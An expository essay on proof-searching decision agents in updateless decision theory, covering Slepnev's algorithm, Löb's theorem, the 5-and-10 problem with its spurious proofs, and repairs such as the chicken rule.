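# Why agents that choose by searching for proofs fail on self-referential problems

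## How an agent can choose by searching for proofs about itself

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well. Its textbook models place the chooser outside the world, where it compares the outcomes of the available actions and picks the action with the best outcome. These models don't fit a computer program that runs inside the world it acts on, because the program's choice is itself a fact about that world and is already determined by the program's code. From about 2009, a group of writers on the web forum LessWrong, some of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to work out what choosing well could mean for such a program.

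A proof-searching agent is a program that looks for mathematical proofs of what each of its actions leads to, then takes the action with the best proven result. Much of the literature calls it "proof-based UDT", after updateless decision theory, the view it grew out of. The procedure fits in a few lines of code and does well on some problems where standard decision theory does badly. It also fails in strange ways, because it uses a system of axioms to reason about its own output, and theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb limit what such a system can prove about itself.

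### A world program with the agent inside it

The setting has two programs. The agent program A() outputs an action. The world program U() runs A() inside itself and outputs the utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Neither program takes input or uses randomness, so each has exactly one possible output. A good agent program should make the output of U() as high as possible in many different worlds, without its designer knowing in advance which one it will face.

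A very small world will serve as the running example. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the puzzles that arise when an agent is part of its environment, use a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5
```

The agent program has access to the source code of U() and to its own. Programmers can give a program its own code through a trick called quining, which avoids the endless text that would result from writing a full copy of the program inside itself. The trick also works in English. Here is an example: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the instruction itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any program can obtain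 its own code in some such way, and the diagonal lemma does the same for sentences of arithmetic. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" for both.

Suppose now that A() outputs 10. It seems obvious that U() would have returned 5 if A() had output 5. This claim is a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give. Because A() is a fixed piece of code, no possible run of it outputs 5, and "A() outputs 5" is false in the same way that "7 is even" is false. There is no generally accepted account of what makes a logical counterfactual correct.

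An outside observer can easily test a different choice by replacing A() with another program and running the world again. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, this works only because the observer has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder that can run with a different agent, and making that division is most of the difficulty. From the inside, there is only one program, and the agent is some part of it.

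### Why anyone needs the answer

Causal decision theory, the academic standard, offers a method for predicting what an action would lead to. The agent draws the world as a graph of causes and effects, cuts the arrows leading into the node for its own action, sets that node to the action it is considering, and reads off the consequences. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, object that the method doesn't explain how to draw the graph, which gets hard when, for example, the agent runs on several machines at once. They also object that on some problems it picks a poor action even when the graph is clear.

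Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs, each of which knows that the other is identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Neither move causally affects the other, so the causal recipe holds the other player's probability of cooperating fixed at some value p. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defecting is better for every value of p, so both programs defect and each gets 1.

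Many decision theorists accept that result. They argue that defection adds 1 whatever the other player does, so defection is rational and the low score is bad luck. Soares and Fallenstein disagree because identical deterministic programs give identical outputs, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0 cannot occur. A comparison that gives weight to those outcomes leaves out a constraint that both players know about. The problem also arises without perfect copies. An AI system is in much the same position towards its programmers if they can predict its move with 90 per cent accuracy.

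*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposed the alternative that became updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is run. The choice affects every program that calls the algorithm and, in effect, every program that calls different code that always computes the same result. Dai called the effects on direct callers "computational consequences" and the wider class, which includes both kinds of effect, "logical consequences". In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, both players make whichever move the algorithm outputs. The payoff is 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so the algorithm outputs "cooperate".

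The hard part is tracing the logical consequences of an output. Dai's agent consults a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to do this, but Dai did not know how it would work. UDT needs logical counterfactuals to recommend anything, and the 2009 proposal assumes they are available.

### Slepnev's algorithm

A year later Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced the mysterious subroutine with a search for formal proofs. In the notation used here, the agent program is:

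```
def A():
    pairs = empty list
    for every proof of length at most N:
        if it proves a statement "A() = a implies U() = u":
            add (a, u) to pairs
    return the action that stands beside the highest u in pairs
```

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and a computer can check whether a given string follows the rules, so this is ordinary computing, though hopelessly slow. (If the list stays empty, the program also needs a default action to return.)

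In the world with the two bills, the search finds two proofs. If A() = 5, the first line of U() does not apply and the second does, so U() returns 5. This is a short proof of "A() = 5 implies U() = 5". If A() = 10, the first line returns 10, which proves "A() = 10 implies U() = 10". Neither proof uses the code of A(). The list now holds (5, 5) and (10, 10). The highest utility on it is 10, so the agent returns 10.

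If the axioms prove only true statements, the search can't find a proof of "A() = 5 implies U() = 1,000,000", even though the agent returns 10, which makes "A() = 5" false, and in formal logic a false premise implies anything. Slepnev's explanation is that the agent acts on whichever pair has the highest u, which makes that pair's premise true. The conclusion must then be true as well, so the highest u on the list is always the utility that U() really returns. In this world U() never returns more than 10, so no pair on the list can have a higher u. The pair (10, 10) is on the list, so the highest u is exactly 10 and the agent takes the ten.

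A reader of Slepnev's post extended the argument to the action not taken. If the search proved both "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" and "A() = 5 implies U() = 3", the two would show that A() = 5 leads to a contradiction, and a few more lines of proof would yield a million after all. So the list holds only the sensible value for each action, provided the length limit leaves room for those extra lines.

As another reader noticed, the argument establishes only what happens when the agent takes the action it actually takes. It shows that U() "would have been" 5 otherwise only in the sense that the search found a certain theorem. The argument also requires the sensible theorems to be short enough to find. In a world too complicated for that, the agent may act on a spurious proof, which is a valid proof that an action has a certain result, where the statement is true only because the agent does not take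 the action.

The approach is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent where it appears in the world program. Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put 1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box always holds 1,000. The world program calls the agent twice, once to determine what goes in the closed box and once to make the choice, without labeling the first call as a prediction. The search finds that taking only the closed box implies a utility of 1,000,000 and taking both implies 1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box.

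Proof search also works when the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma is a program with different code that provably gives the same output as A(). "A() = cooperate implies U() = 2" is then a theorem, and the search can find it even if the world program never mentions A() by name. An approach built on graphs would first need some way to recognise the two programs as the same algorithm, and Soares and Fallenstein ask how it could do that if one of them were in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately scrambled. Proof search needs no separate recognition step, because the proof itself establishes that the two outputs are equal.

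One commenter asked what the search adds in practice when every call to A() is explicit, since one could replace each call with a constant, run the world once per constant and keep the constant with the best result. Slepnev replied that it adds little beyond catching the disguised copies. His aim had been to show that a deterministic program with full knowledge of itself can still compare its options.

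### The logic behind the search

The agents in this literature usually search for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. These axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. PA proves, for example, that x + y = y + x for all x and y. Arithmetic is also enough for reasoning about programs, because we can assign a number to every program and proof. "A() outputs 5" then becomes a claim about numbers, which PA may or may not prove.

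A system of axioms is sound if it proves only statements that are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Soundness is the stronger property. Mathematicians take PA to be sound, and Slepnev's argument relies on that soundness.

In formal logic, "P implies Q" is the material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. So "if 2 + 2 = 5, then U() = 1,000,000" is true, because 2 + 2 is not 5. The material conditional is a poor match for what people mean by "if I did that, this would happen", as an example from the discussion of Slepnev's post shows. Suppose U() returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent relies on two conditionals, "A() = 1 implies U() = 1" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, the first only because the agent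 did not take action 1. An adviser could therefore lead an agent to a bad choice using only true conditionals. Slepnev's agent has a chance of avoiding this because it requires proofs, and the easiest proofs go through the code of U().

Relying on proofs creates a problem because a contradiction implies every statement, a principle logicians call explosion. An agent that can prove it will not take some action can therefore prove any claim about the results of taking it. For example, if PA proves that A() is not 5, then adding the assumption A() = 5 produces a contradiction, so PA also proves "A() = 5 implies U() = 0" and "A() = 5 implies U() = 1,000,000".

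Statements about provability need a compact notation. Write □X for "X is provable in PA" and ⊥ for a contradiction. Then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥, with ¬ for "not", means that it is consistent. The box is shorthand for a sentence of arithmetic, roughly "some number encodes a proof of X", so PA can prove things about boxes. Three rules govern them:

- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X. (PA proves 1 + 1 = 2, and also proves that this is provable.)
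- PA proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y. (Chaining two proofs gives a proof.)
- PA proves □X → □□X. (If a proof exists, one can prove that it exists by checking it.)

Bailitis, in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, calls these rules by their usual name, the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb derivability conditions. They do not include the tempting rule that whatever is provable is true, □X → X. Anyone who trusts PA believes every instance of this rule, but PA proves very few of them.

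The most famous instance is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥, the statement of its own consistency. To remedy this, we can add that statement as an axiom, which gives a stronger system, PA+1, but PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either. Adding the statement that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2, and n such steps from PA give PA+n.

The theorem also explains why Slepnev's agent does not find a proof that A() is not 5. Someone reading the code can reason that the list holds only (5, 5) and (10, 10), so A() = 10, so A() is not 5. If the agent could find that proof, the principle of explosion would let it fill the list with nonsense pairs. But the reader ruled out further pairs by assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. PA does prove A() = 10 in another way, by writing out the program's entire run step by step. That proof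 includes a search through every proof up to length N, so it is far longer than N and the agent's search never reaches it.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability, which is true but unprovable. Henkin's sentence could apparently be either provable or unprovable. Löb answered the question in 1955 with a more general result: if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X. Henkin's sentence satisfies the condition by construction, so it is provable.

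PA proves "if X is provable in PA, then X" only if it proves X. For example, it proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in PA, then 0 = 1" only if it proves 0 = 1.

To prove this, suppose PA proves □X → X. Quining gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "□L → X".

1. PA proves L → (□L → X), because of how L was chosen.
2. By the first two rules for boxes, PA proves □L → (□□L → □X).
3. By the third rule, PA proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2 this gives □L → □X.
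4. By the supposition, □X → X. So PA proves □L → X.
5. But "□L → X" is equivalent to L. So PA proves L.
6. By the first rule, PA proves □L. With step 4, PA proves X.

Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. The statement that PA is consistent is ¬□⊥, which is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, because "not P" is the same as "P implies a contradiction". If PA proved its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of X, it would also prove ⊥.

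Löb's theorem, which is about unusual self-referential sentences, also applies to a program choosing between two bills. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes Patrick LaVictoire's explanation that this basic kind of self-reference appears whenever an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Suppose a program's code makes it act on a proof of X, and the action makes X true. PA can follow the code to prove that the program would act on such a proof and make X true. This gives PA a proof of □X → X, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X.

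Barasz and colleagues apply Löb's theorem to an agent called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look stable. Let X be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes □X → X provable in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X, and both copies cooperate. The outcome is good because X is desirable, but the theorem applies equally to undesirable statements, and the same reasoning can produce spurious proofs. Löb's theorem also stops an agent from proving, as a general rule, that whatever a successor with the same proof system proves is true. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

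### Evaluating an agent level by level

Working out such cases by hand is slow and error-prone, but a method from provability logic reduces many of them to filling in a table. Provability logic is also called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain only letters for statements, the ordinary connectives and the box, so it has no "for all" and no arithmetic. Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* explains that GL still proves exactly those patterns of provability that PA proves for every choice of statements.

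To apply it, one has to turn programs into formulas. Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* does this for an idealised agent with a provability oracle, a device that reports correctly whether a statement has a proof of any length. The agent has two actions, and the world pays 10 for a1 and 5 for a2:

```
def A():
    if "A() = a1 implies U() = 10" is provable: return a1
    if "A() = a2 implies U() = 10" is provable: return a2
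    return a2
```

Let p stand for "A() = a1" and q for "U() = 10". The agent's code amounts to p ↔ □(p → q), where ↔ means "exactly when", and the world's code amounts to q ↔ p. The world can run the agent and use the result, so p can appear in the world's formula without a box. But if the agent ran the world, the world would run the agent again, and so on without end. The agent therefore has to rely on proofs, which is why everything on the right of its formula is inside a box. Because of this, the circular definition of p has a solution that is unique up to provable equivalence.

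The solution comes from evaluating the formulas at level 0, then level 1, then level 2 and so on, under two rules. At level 0 every boxed statement is true. At any higher level, □X is true exactly when X is true at all the levels below. Everything outside a box follows the ordinary rules of "and", "or" and "not". A box depends only on lower levels, so there is never any circularity, and one can start at the bottom and work up:

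| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |

Level 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and so, by explosion, proves everything, which makes every box true there. At level 1 PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at level 2 PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. In reality all of these systems are consistent, so a formula's real truth value is the one it settles on as the levels rise. The table also shows which systems prove a formula. PA proves it if it is true at every level, and PA+n proves it if it is true from level n upwards. The last row therefore shows Gödel's second theorem again. The consistency of PA is true, but PA cannot prove it because it is false at level 0, while PA+1 can.

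Löb's theorem looks almost obvious in this form. Suppose □X → X is true at every level. At level 0, □X is true because there are no lower levels, so X is true. At level 1, X is true at every lower level, so □X is true, and therefore X is true. The same reasoning applies at each higher level, so X is true at every level.

The levels form a simple kind of Kripke model, a set of possible worlds some of which are accessible from others. The level of a world is what Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Provability logic* calls its rank, the length of the longest chain of worlds below it. For formulas with no unresolved letters, such as those in the table, a computer can decide provability in polynomial time, whereas the general problem for GL is much harder (PSPACE-complete). *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) reports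 a program that uses these models to compute how two such agents act against each other. The paper's agents, like Fallenstein's, consult an oracle that no one could build, but Löb's theorem also has versions for proofs of limited length, and the results carry over with suitable limits.

In the table for the agent above, the box in p ↔ □(p → q) is true at level 0, so p is true, and so is q. Then p → q holds at level 0, so the box is true at level 1, and p and q are true at every level by the same reasoning. The agent takes a1 and gets 10, and PA proves that it does.

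If the utilities are swapped, so that a2 yields 10 and a1 yields 5, the agent's action depends on the level. The world's formula is now q ↔ ¬p. At level 0 every box is true, so the agent's first test succeeds and it returns a1, for a utility of 5. At level 1 the box is true only if p → q held at level 0. It didn't, because p was true and q was false there. So p is false at level 1, the agent returns a2, and the utility is 10. Every higher level also requires p → q to have held at level 0, so the result is the same at all of them. The agent therefore actually takes a2 and gets 10. PA+1 proves this, but PA alone cannot even prove that the agent avoids a1, because the agent takes a1 at level 0.

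## Proofs that become true because the agent acts on them

A small change to Slepnev's search makes the agent take the five-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant give such an agent for the same world of two bills:

```
def A():
    for every proof of length at most N:
        if it proves "(A() = 5 implies U() = x) and (A() = 10 implies U() = y)"
           with x greater than y:
            return 5
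    return 10
```

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. The agent returns 10 by default and returns 5 only if it finds a proof that 5 is worth more. If N is large enough, it finds such a proof and returns 5, even though U() simply returns the value of the bill. This is called the 5-and-10 problem.

The theorem that misleads the agent is "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0". The second half is vacuously true, although it looks false. The agent takes the five, so the premise "A() = 10" is false, and a material conditional with a false premise is true.

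### The derivation

That explains why P is true once the agent has taken the five, and Löb's theorem explains why P has a proof. The argument is simplest for an agent with a provability oracle, because such an agent learns that P is provable exactly when P is provable.

1. □P → A() = 5. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent's code returns 5 if P is provable.
2. A() = 5 → U() = 5, by the code of the world.
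3. A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0), because A() has only one output, so the inner premise is false.
4. A() = 5 → P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □P → P, from lines 1 and 4.
6. P, by Löb's theorem.
7. A() = 5, because P is provable and the agent acts on it.

The level-by-level method gives the same result. At level 0 every box is true, so the agent takes the five, which makes P true there. That makes □P true at level 1, and the pattern repeats at each higher level. A limit on proof length doesn't by itself prevent this. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited resources, and the agent with limit N goes wrong once N is large enough for the derivation to fit.

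In this world P amounts to "A() = 5". Its first half is a theorem, and its second half, "A() = 10 implies U() = 0", can hold only if A() is not 10, because U() returns 10 for the ten. So the agent takes the five if it can prove that it will. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* illustrates this with an agent that does something disastrous if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. By Löb's theorem, that agent does the disastrous thing. Hardly anyone would write such a rule on purpose, but it is hard to notice when the code only compares x with y.

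Further thought doesn't correct the mistake. The theorem "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" is still provable, and the agent may well find it. Together with P, it proves that A() is not 10, which is true. Demski and Garrabrant use the term spurious counterfactuals for a wider pattern in which an agent wrongly rates an action as bad, avoids it, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the rating.

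In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski compares the agent with a person who knows she will take the ten. If asked what would happen if she took the five, she may give an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind. Her answer does no harm because she takes the ten anyway. The agent makes its absurd prediction about taking the ten, so it never does.

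A reader objected that nobody had defined this program to maximise anything, so returning 5 is not a malfunction. Demski accepted that the program does what its code specifies, but complained that the design is supposed to do well and doesn't. He said that a programmer who had never heard of spurious proofs might write it by accident, and that someone had once seriously proposed something like it.

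### What the argument needs from the search

Another reader asked why the same reasoning doesn't prove the reverse. Let M be "A() = 10 implies U() = 10, and A() = 5 implies U() = 0". Taking the ten would make M true, just as taking the five makes P true. But a proof of M doesn't make this agent take the ten. It takes the ten only if there is no proof in favour of five, and PA can't rule out such a proof without assuming its own consistency. Line 1 of the derivation therefore has no counterpart for M. Demski replied that the asymmetry comes from the agent's source code. If the two bills were swapped in the code, the agent would take the ten, by Löb's theorem.

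The argument therefore depends on line 1. PA must be able to prove, from the agent's code, that if P has a proof, the agent takes the five, whatever else the search finds. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a more natural agent would stop at the first proof that ranks the two actions. A proof of P doesn't guarantee that such an agent takes the five, since it might find a proof in favour of ten first. To get line 1, PA would have to show that no contrary proof comes first, and the obvious way to do that is to assume consistency again. The post adds that an agent built to look only for P would satisfy line 1 but is too strange to teach us much.

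The objection is right that this derivation fails for agents that stop at the first proof. That doesn't make such an agent safe, because it acts on the first proof it finds, so its choice depends on the order of the search. With two bills and a search that tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the genuine proofs are only a few lines long. The charge of strangeness is less convincing, because Demski and Garrabrant's agent accepts any proof that five beats the default, and "keep to the default unless something is provably better" is an ordinary design. Demski worries that people who build theorem provers think of the proofs as already there and don't usually ask which theorems their search order might make true.

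### Slepnev's malicious proof searcher

An adviser can mislead an agent with true conditionals. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), showed that demanding proofs, which had seemed like a defence, can fail to prevent this.

His agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it only if it establishes that some action is the best one. The obvious way to write this is as a program A(P) that takes a proof P as input, where P is a proof about A(P). But then P would have to contain its own full text and more besides. Slepnev therefore added a third program, Q(), which generates the proof, so that the proof can refer to Q() instead of quoting itself. With the two bills in place of his numbered actions, the programs are:

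```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 5: return 5
    return 10

def A(P):
    if P correctly proves that some action a is the best one:
        return a
    otherwise choose by some other method
```

The agent accepts a proof only if it shows that action a yields some utility u and that any other output of A(Q()) yields at most u. Let X be the statement "A(Q()) = 5 implies U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 5 implies U() ≤ 5". The program Q() goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds a proof of X, then outputs that proof. X and the code of Q refer to each other, which quining makes possible.

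Suppose X is provable. Then Q() eventually finds a proof of it, the agent checks the proof and returns 5, and U() returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is vacuously true because its premise is false. All of this follows from the code of the three programs, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X. Q() therefore finds a proof, and the agent returns 5.

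The axioms here are sound, and the agent has checked a valid proof. Vladimir Nesov, whose ideas Slepnev's original algorithm built on, said the problem arises because Q() rejects every genuine proof and accepts only the spurious one, and the agent then acts on what it receives. An ordinary search would accept any proof. Slepnev concluded that a "mathematical intuition module", which Dai's proposal had left unspecified, must do more than always return valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead an agent to arbitrary actions.

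In this example the trap is in the program that supplies the proof. A reader asked whether a cleverly written world program could also trap an ordinary agent, which searches proofs in order of length and acts on the first suitable one. Slepnev didn't know. Another reader proposed several such worlds. Slepnev objected to an early one because the agent might find a different proof first, so "if provable, then true" was no longer evident from the code. The discussion didn't settle the question.

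### Proof length and search order

Slepnev also warned that a designer could build a bad searcher by accident. Suppose the world runs a long computation before it pays out the ten:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    carry out a long and complicated computation
    return 10
```

A genuine proof that ten is better must establish what the second branch returns, so it gets longer as that branch's computation does. The spurious proof shows only that the agent never enters that branch, so it stays about as short as before. Suppose the designer tries to save time by having the search start with the actions likely to have shorter proofs. The search then begins with the five. If it looks only for proofs that five is best until it finds one, it has the same bias as Q(), although nobody intended any harm.

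Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about any world that is hard to predict. Replacing a simple world with a provably equivalent but more complicated one hardly lengthens the spurious proofs. Slepnev adds that if the long branch returns 0 instead of 10, a spurious proof may lead the agent to take the five, which is now the correct choice. A designer who looked only at the agent's results would not notice anything wrong.

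A limit N on proof length can protect an agent that finishes its search before it chooses, as Slepnev's 2010 agent does. If the agent can prove "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" within the limit, it ranks that theorem above "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" and takes the ten. The limit also excludes the proof that simulates the agent's whole run, which is too long. But N has to exceed the length of the genuine proofs.

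The length of those proofs depends on facts about the world that the designer doesn't know in advance. For any limit N, if the computation in the second branch is long enough, the proof of the genuine theorem about the ten will be longer than N. The agent may then take the five only because it has no good theorem about the ten. No particular value of N follows from what makes a choice good, so the limit is arbitrary, and two agents with the same goals but different limits may take different bills.

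In Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), the agent sets its own margin. It searches until it has one theorem for each action and notes the length L of the longest proof. It then applies the chicken rule to all proofs shorter than 10^L, taking any action that one of them proves it won't take. Nesov described this as taking the first argument it finds and then defending it against close competitors. The margin is still too small in a world where the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the genuine ones. Slepnev had not found such a world but thought it was probably possible to construct one.

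Short proofs are not always a sign of genuine consequences, either. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* answers a conjecture by Garrabrant with this idealised pair of programs:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        else: return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10": return 1
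    return 2
```

PA has a short proof that action 1 yields 0, even though PA is consistent and action 1 would therefore intuitively yield 10. The proof supposes that A() = 1. The agent's code then implies that PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10". PA also proves that this proof exists, and hence that A() = 1, so it proves U() = 10. By the world's code, this means PA proves its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem then implies that PA is inconsistent, so U() = 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. A longer search would not help, because PA has no proof that action 1 yields 10.

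### Satisficers, maximisers and meliorizers

Some agents avoid the 5-and-10 problem because they never compare two actions. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, starts from a rule that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed for agents that build successors. Under this rule, an agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves some goal G. If G is "U() is at least 7", the agent is a satisficer, which looks for a good enough result without checking whether a better one is available.

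| Decision rule | What the agent proves before it acts | Does it rely on a claim about an action it doesn't take? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | The chosen action yields at least a fixed amount | No |
| Maximiser | What each action yields | Yes |
| Meliorizer | The chosen action yields more than the default | Yes |

A satisficer is safe because it takes the action its theorem is about, which makes the theorem's premise true. Suppose a satisficer with a target of 7 could prove "A() = 5 implies U() ≥ 7" in the world of the two bills. It might then take the five, and U() would return 5. But sound axioms prove only truths, so U() would have to be at least 7. No such proof can exist, and the satisficer takes the ten once it has proved that the ten is good enough. The drawback is that a satisficer with a target of 5 has no reason to prefer the ten.

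A maximiser needs a theorem of the form "if I take this action, I get this utility" for every action, but it takes only one action, so only one of those theorems has a true premise. In Fallenstein's example, the agent proves that taking the five yields 5 and that taking the ten yields 1. It therefore takes the five, which makes the claim about the ten vacuously true. Sound axioms don't obviously rule this out, and Slepnev's malicious proof searcher shows that it can happen.

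Realistic agents can rarely find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. Fallenstein therefore proposes the meliorizer, an agent that keeps to a default action unless it can prove within a time limit that another action yields more. This design is far more practical, but it has the same problem because it still compares the action it takes with one it doesn't. Suppose the default is to take the ten. If the agent proves that taking the ten yields 1, it takes the five, and the claim becomes vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer of this kind.

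Arbital's *Other-izing* treats the choice among the three rules as an open problem. The problem is to find a rule that suits an agent with limited resources better than any of the three and that the agent would not, on reflection, want to replace.

### Repairs that don't work

Replacing the conditionals with an extra axiom does not eliminate the spurious proofs. Suppose the agent adds "A() = a" to PA and looks for proofs of "U() = u". By the deduction theorem, PA with this axiom proves "U() = u" exactly when PA alone proves "A() = a implies U() = u". The agent would therefore find equivalent theorems, including the spurious ones.

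The agent could instead rule out any action if assuming that it takes that action contradicts PA. To rule out the ten, it needs a proof that A() is not 10. Such a proof can also be self-fulfilling, because an agent that rules out the ten takes the five.

The level method shows that an instruction for a case that never arises can decide what the agent does. An agent with an oracle for these tests needs an instruction for what to do if it strikes out both bills, which can happen only if PA is inconsistent. Suppose its designer writes "return 5". At level 0 every box is true, so the agent strikes out both bills and returns 5. At level 1 it strikes out only the ten, because "A() is not 10" was true at level 0 and "A() is not 5" was false, so it takes the five. The same happens at every higher level, so the agent really does take the five. If the designer had written "return 10", it would take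 the ten.

A more drastic repair is to hide the agent's code from its own search. Line 1 of the derivation depends on that code, so the Löb argument can't start without it, and the agent takes the ten by looking at U() alone. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a similar repair in which the agent reasons about copies of itself that are hard-coded to take a given action at this one decision. A commenter replied that this works because it restores the boundary between agent and world.

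Slepnev explained the problem with this boundary to a reader who wanted to rewrite U() as a function that takes the agent as its input. There are many ways to rewrite it, and if the world contains both the agent and a slightly altered program that always gives the same output, the rewriting may identify only one of them. The agent then defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own equivalent, the kind of mistake proof search was meant to avoid.

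Others have proposed making the agent uncertain, but Demski and Garrabrant reply that if an agent is 95 per cent sure it is in a 5-and-10 problem, the usual proof often still works within that 95 per cent. A reader of *Decision Theory* who posts as Gurkenglas proposed a more careful version, in which the agent always leaves an infinitesimal chance ε of taking the other bill and looks for a proof of how its utility depends on the probabilities. If this agent proved that the ten yields 0, it would take the five with probability 1 − ε and expect 5 − 5ε, but its true expected utility would be 5 + 5ε. Acting on the theorem would make it false, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

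Garrabrant answered with a world in which the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the ten. The agent can prove that the twin does the same as it does, which gives a utility of 5 + 5p. If it can also prove that the twin takes the five, the utility is 5 − 5p. Gurkenglas had not specified what the agent does with two incompatible results, so Garrabrant assumed that it takes the five. A proof that the twin takes the five would then lead both to take it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent's built-in doubt about its own action doesn't prevent this, because the proof is about the twin's action. Gurkenglas replied that the twin's action is also subject to chance, so neither could prove that they will match. Garrabrant suggested having the agent act so as to expose the inconsistency, much as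 the chicken rule does, and thought that an agent with such a rule would hardly need the infinitesimal chances.

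## Two ways to block misleading proofs: the chicken rule and searching by outcome

A proof-searching agent has a problem when it can prove that it will not take some action, because explosion then lets it prove anything about that action's results. Vladimir Nesov's remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent that can prove it will not take an action immediately takes it. The name comes from the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The agent plays against the universe, ready to falsify any theorem about what it won't do.

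Nesov had formulated the rule explicitly by April 2011. Later that year he pointed out that it gives a much cleaner result for an agent with a provability oracle, and Slepnev (2011) wrote up the proof in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

### The agent and its two lemmas

The agent works in three steps:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() is not a": return a
    for each action a:
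        find a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
        (if there is none for some action, give up)
    return the action with the highest u
```

A halting oracle determines whether any given program ever stops. It can serve as a provability oracle when applied to a program that searches for a proof of a given statement and stops if it finds one.

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. Action 1 takes only the closed box and action 2 takes both:

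```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1: return box2
    return box1 + box2
```

By Lemma 1, PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". Both proofs use the code of U() but not the code of A(), because the action determines what is in the closed box.

Lemma 2 states that PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA also proved "A() = 1 implies U() = 42". With Lemma 1, A() = 1 would then imply two different values of U(), so PA would prove that A() is not 1. The agent would find this theorem in its first step and return 1, making the theorem false. Sound axioms have no false theorems, so PA cannot prove this implication. The same argument works for action 2 and any other wrong utility.

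The agent therefore doesn't act in the first step. In the second, it finds that taking only the closed box yields exactly 1,000,000 and taking both boxes yields exactly 1,000, so it takes only the closed box.

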